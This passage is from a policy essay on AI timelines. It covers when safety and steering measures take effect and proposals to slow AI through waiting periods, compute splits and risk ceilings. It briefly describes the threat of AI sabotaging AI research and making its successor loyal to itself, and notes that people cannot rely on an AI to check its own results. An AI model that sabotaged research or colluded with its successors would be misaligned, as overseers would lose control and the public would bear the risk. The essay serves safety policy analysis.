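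However, extra work in the short case may not achieve much. Toby Ord pointed out in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some research has many steps that must be done in order, so adding people later can't make up for a late start. If aligning a superintelligence takes ten years of such work, doubling the effort during the last two won't help. Ord also thought that people see a danger more clearly when it is close, which is a reason to leave some of the detailed research until later. Choosing a direction, learning skills and recruiting people are better done early because they improve all the work that follows.

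A funder who accepts the tenfold weight should not dismiss slow measures, but should require more of them. With equal odds and equal weights, a measure with the nine-year second stage must eventually achieve about 1.8 times as much as one without it to be equally valuable. If the short case has ten times the weight, the slower measure must achieve about 3.5 times as much. Some slow measures may well do so, since changing the equipment people use can matter far more than changing what inventors patent.

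Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. Their suggested triggers include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August. That figure covers only one company and a somewhat different quantity, but a funder who adopts the research trigger should have fast measures ready to pay for.

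### Steering during the takeoff period

People might still be able to influence the outcome once AI does most AI research. In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

If this takeoff period began in exactly two years, 31 percent of a research response with the same lag as energy patents would have arrived by then, and 46 percent would have arrived by the start of the most dangerous three months. Counting only what arrives before takeoff therefore leaves out about a third of the response that could arrive in time to help.

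Effects that arrive early in the takeoff period are more valuable because they protect people for longer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what a month's pause in capability research is worth if safety research continues. Let $m$ be the safety knowledge gained in the month, $A$ the total danger still ahead, and $w$ the monthly danger of using the current model while waiting. The danger that the pause removes is approximately

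$$v = mA - w.$$

Danger here is a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe might happen. A cumulative hazard of $H$ means a probability of $1-e^{-H}$, so the scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to 1.386. With safety research at its usual 5 percent of computing power, a month at the start is worth

$$0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002 \approx 0.117,$$

or about 8 percent of all the danger ahead. The value then falls, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. By that point the model in use is already dangerous, and little of the journey remains for new knowledge to protect. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start and moves its capability computing to safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

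The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late than early. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time is most valuable when AI is most capable, because going too fast is then more dangerous and the AI can help with alignment and government. The same reasoning suggests that much early safety work may be wasted, because a later system could redo it with little effort or show that it doesn't apply to more advanced models.

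Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and that half of the earliest knowledge loses its value. The best time to begin the year-long pause then moves from the start to month 9.2. But an immediate pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the best date, so starting immediately gets 94 percent of the benefit. If the early knowledge keeps its value, the tripling doesn't change the best date.

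A threefold improvement may be too cautious, since Gan assumes that capability research becomes ten times as fast. If safety research sped up as much, AI could redo a year of early work in about five weeks. Five weeks would still be a long time if most of the danger fell within three months. People would also need to check the AI's results, and they can't safely leave that to the same AI. Early work on monitoring and testing is therefore harder to replace than early work on problems whose answers are easy to verify.

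A more serious objection is that the direction of AI may already be fixed by the time a slow measure takes effect. The AI Futures Project worries that AI will become able to sabotage AI research and make the next model loyal to itself. Once that happened, new grants and rules would change little, even if AI had not yet transformed the economy. For someone who expects this early in the takeoff period, the deadline for steering AI comes before transformative AI, so the fourth premise allows too much time.

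If people have lost control by the end of the takeoff period, effects that arrive afterwards come too late. If people are still in control, AI may soon provide the same benefits anyway, which would make a research programme due to finish a few years later much less useful. Equipment keeps more of its value, because even if AI designs a better air filter, somebody still has to install it in millions of buildings. Steering towards AI that complements workers could also keep bringing benefits for years if companies change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

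### Proposals to delay AI

Delaying AI would give steering more time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive or act on their own, so researchers could learn little about these dangers by studying them. This is Ord's point that a danger is easier to see clearly when it is close. Amodei now thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

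In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could become longer.

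The AI Futures Project suggests stronger measures. The US government could require companies to do one or more of the following:

- stop improving their best models for a time and use all their computing power to serve customers;
- give at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety research, and publish that research;
- do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
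- keep the risk they create below a limit set by the government, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

Publication is meant to discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety research. An auditor may not be able to tell the two apart, but a company has little reason to disguise its work if competitors get the results too.

The group prefers the risk limit in the long run because it would slow companies only when they were creating too much danger. A fixed division of computing power adds most of its extra time early, while models are relatively weak. But a risk limit requires competent outside assessors who can resist pressure from companies and governments. The group admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk by ordinary standards. For comparison, aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight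 hours.

### What the extra time would buy

A 60-day wait for each new model delays AI by less than 60 days per model, because researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total delay using the AI Futures Project's model of the takeoff period. In that model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

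The table shows how much these delays would help a steering measure if AI would otherwise arrive in exactly two years and the measure continued at its normal pace during the delay.

| Delay | Research response in time | Share with a nine-year second stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 2.4% |
| 37 days (14-day wait) | 33% | 2.7% |
| 90 days | 34% | 3.0% |
| 126 days (60-day wait) | 36% | 3.2% |
| 1 year | 43% | 5.0% |
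| 2 years | 53% | 8.2% |

Ninety more days add about 3 percentage points to the research response, and a year adds about 12. For a measure with two slow stages, more than nine tenths of the effect would still come too late even with the two years that Amodei hopes for. A delay helps fast work much more. For example, a safety method that needed 27 months would miss a deadline two years away, but the 126-day delay would let it finish in time.

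The wait is also meant to let people test a new model before it influences its successors. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer register each version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, since stopping it might lead companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let untried improvements accumulate until they all came into use at once. A short wait could therefore prevent some disasters even if it gave steering almost no extra time.

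In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by its full length, six of them would add only 84 days. He compares AI companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than go slightly slower.

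### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

In Gan's model, a government must commit to two limits before it knows how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling limits the monthly danger of catastrophe, and a development deadline limits how many months late any new capability may arrive. The government sets the deadline because a rival might otherwise take the lead.

Gan sets the ceiling at a total hazard of about 5 percent a month for three companies and the deadline at 12 months. Takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, so it may now last 30. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, and research has to halve that danger 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. It fits within 30 months only if safety research is at least

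$$\frac{17.2}{30} \approx 57\%$$

as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, no rule can keep both promises.

The laboratory needs somewhat more than this minimum because it also has to develop the models. Gan proposes that it spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, and then carry out the development it would have done at full speed. Computing power quadruples in a year in the model, so capability research that would have taken half of the laboratory's computing power takes only an eighth a year later. Most of the rest can go to safety. This plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent.

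The figure of 17.2 months is based on the assumption that a safety discovery protects people immediately. If each discovery took six months to reach the models, research done in the last six months would come too late, and the minimum productivity would rise from 57 to 72 percent. With a one-year lag, it would be 96 percent. With a lag of more than four years, like that of learning from human feedback, keeping both promises would be impossible. The response lag therefore matters as much for a plan to delay AI as for steering.

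Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan's figure for its productivity and the 75 percent risk both rest on the AI Futures Project's guesses. In surveys, AI researchers put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk doesn't change the productivity thresholds if the ceiling falls in proportion, but it reduces how much the delay improves safety.

### Rivals, customers and the law

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that it would let China win. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models and methods. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. By this estimate, the United States could accept the one-year delay in the table without being overtaken,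 but not the two-year one.

Anthropic argues that the American lead over China could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the United States enforced its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. That would leave room for a longer delay, although Anthropic has an interest in rules that would hold back its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also replies to the objection by pointing to America's present advantage and its other ways of restraining China. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that a company can make the industry safer by leading it, since a company that leads encourages everyone else to go faster.

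The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China could gain years or even decades but would take longer to negotiate. It would also need checks that both governments trusted. Scientific American reports that Anthropic would pause only if the other leading laboratories took part and there was a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that Amodei probably wants to continue at full speed.

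Customers would bear much of the loss. Under Gan's year of safety research followed by repeated development, they would get no computing power for 30 months and, over five years, would lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have had. If safety research turned out to be as productive as Gan assumes, they would lose only 4.1 percent under a version with 7.5 months of research at the start. But even the version with a year of research assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, and a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that.

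Some of the lost services would matter a great deal. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If Amodei is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much risk it removes, so the uncertainty about safety research matters a great deal.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. This gives outsiders a good reason to want rules that the company can't write or withdraw, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would fail.

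Others doubt that a slowdown is needed yet. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, finds good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore recommends that the government define in advance when automated research becomes too risky, and act only if companies pass that point.

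This would avoid an unnecessary delay. But the AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed a dangerous milestone, it may have passed worse ones. The group wants to test the rules now, for example by requiring companies to use 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for published safety research.

A law to slow AI would also have a response lag. One commenter on the AI Futures Project proposal expected a new US law to take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, including the time to write the rule and staff an agency. Another replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days. If the median wait for transformative AI is two years, a rule that takes four years has a 25 percent chance of being in force before it arrives, and one that takes six months has an 84 percent chance. Governments can shorten this lag by drafting the law and choosing the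 auditors before they decide whether to use them.
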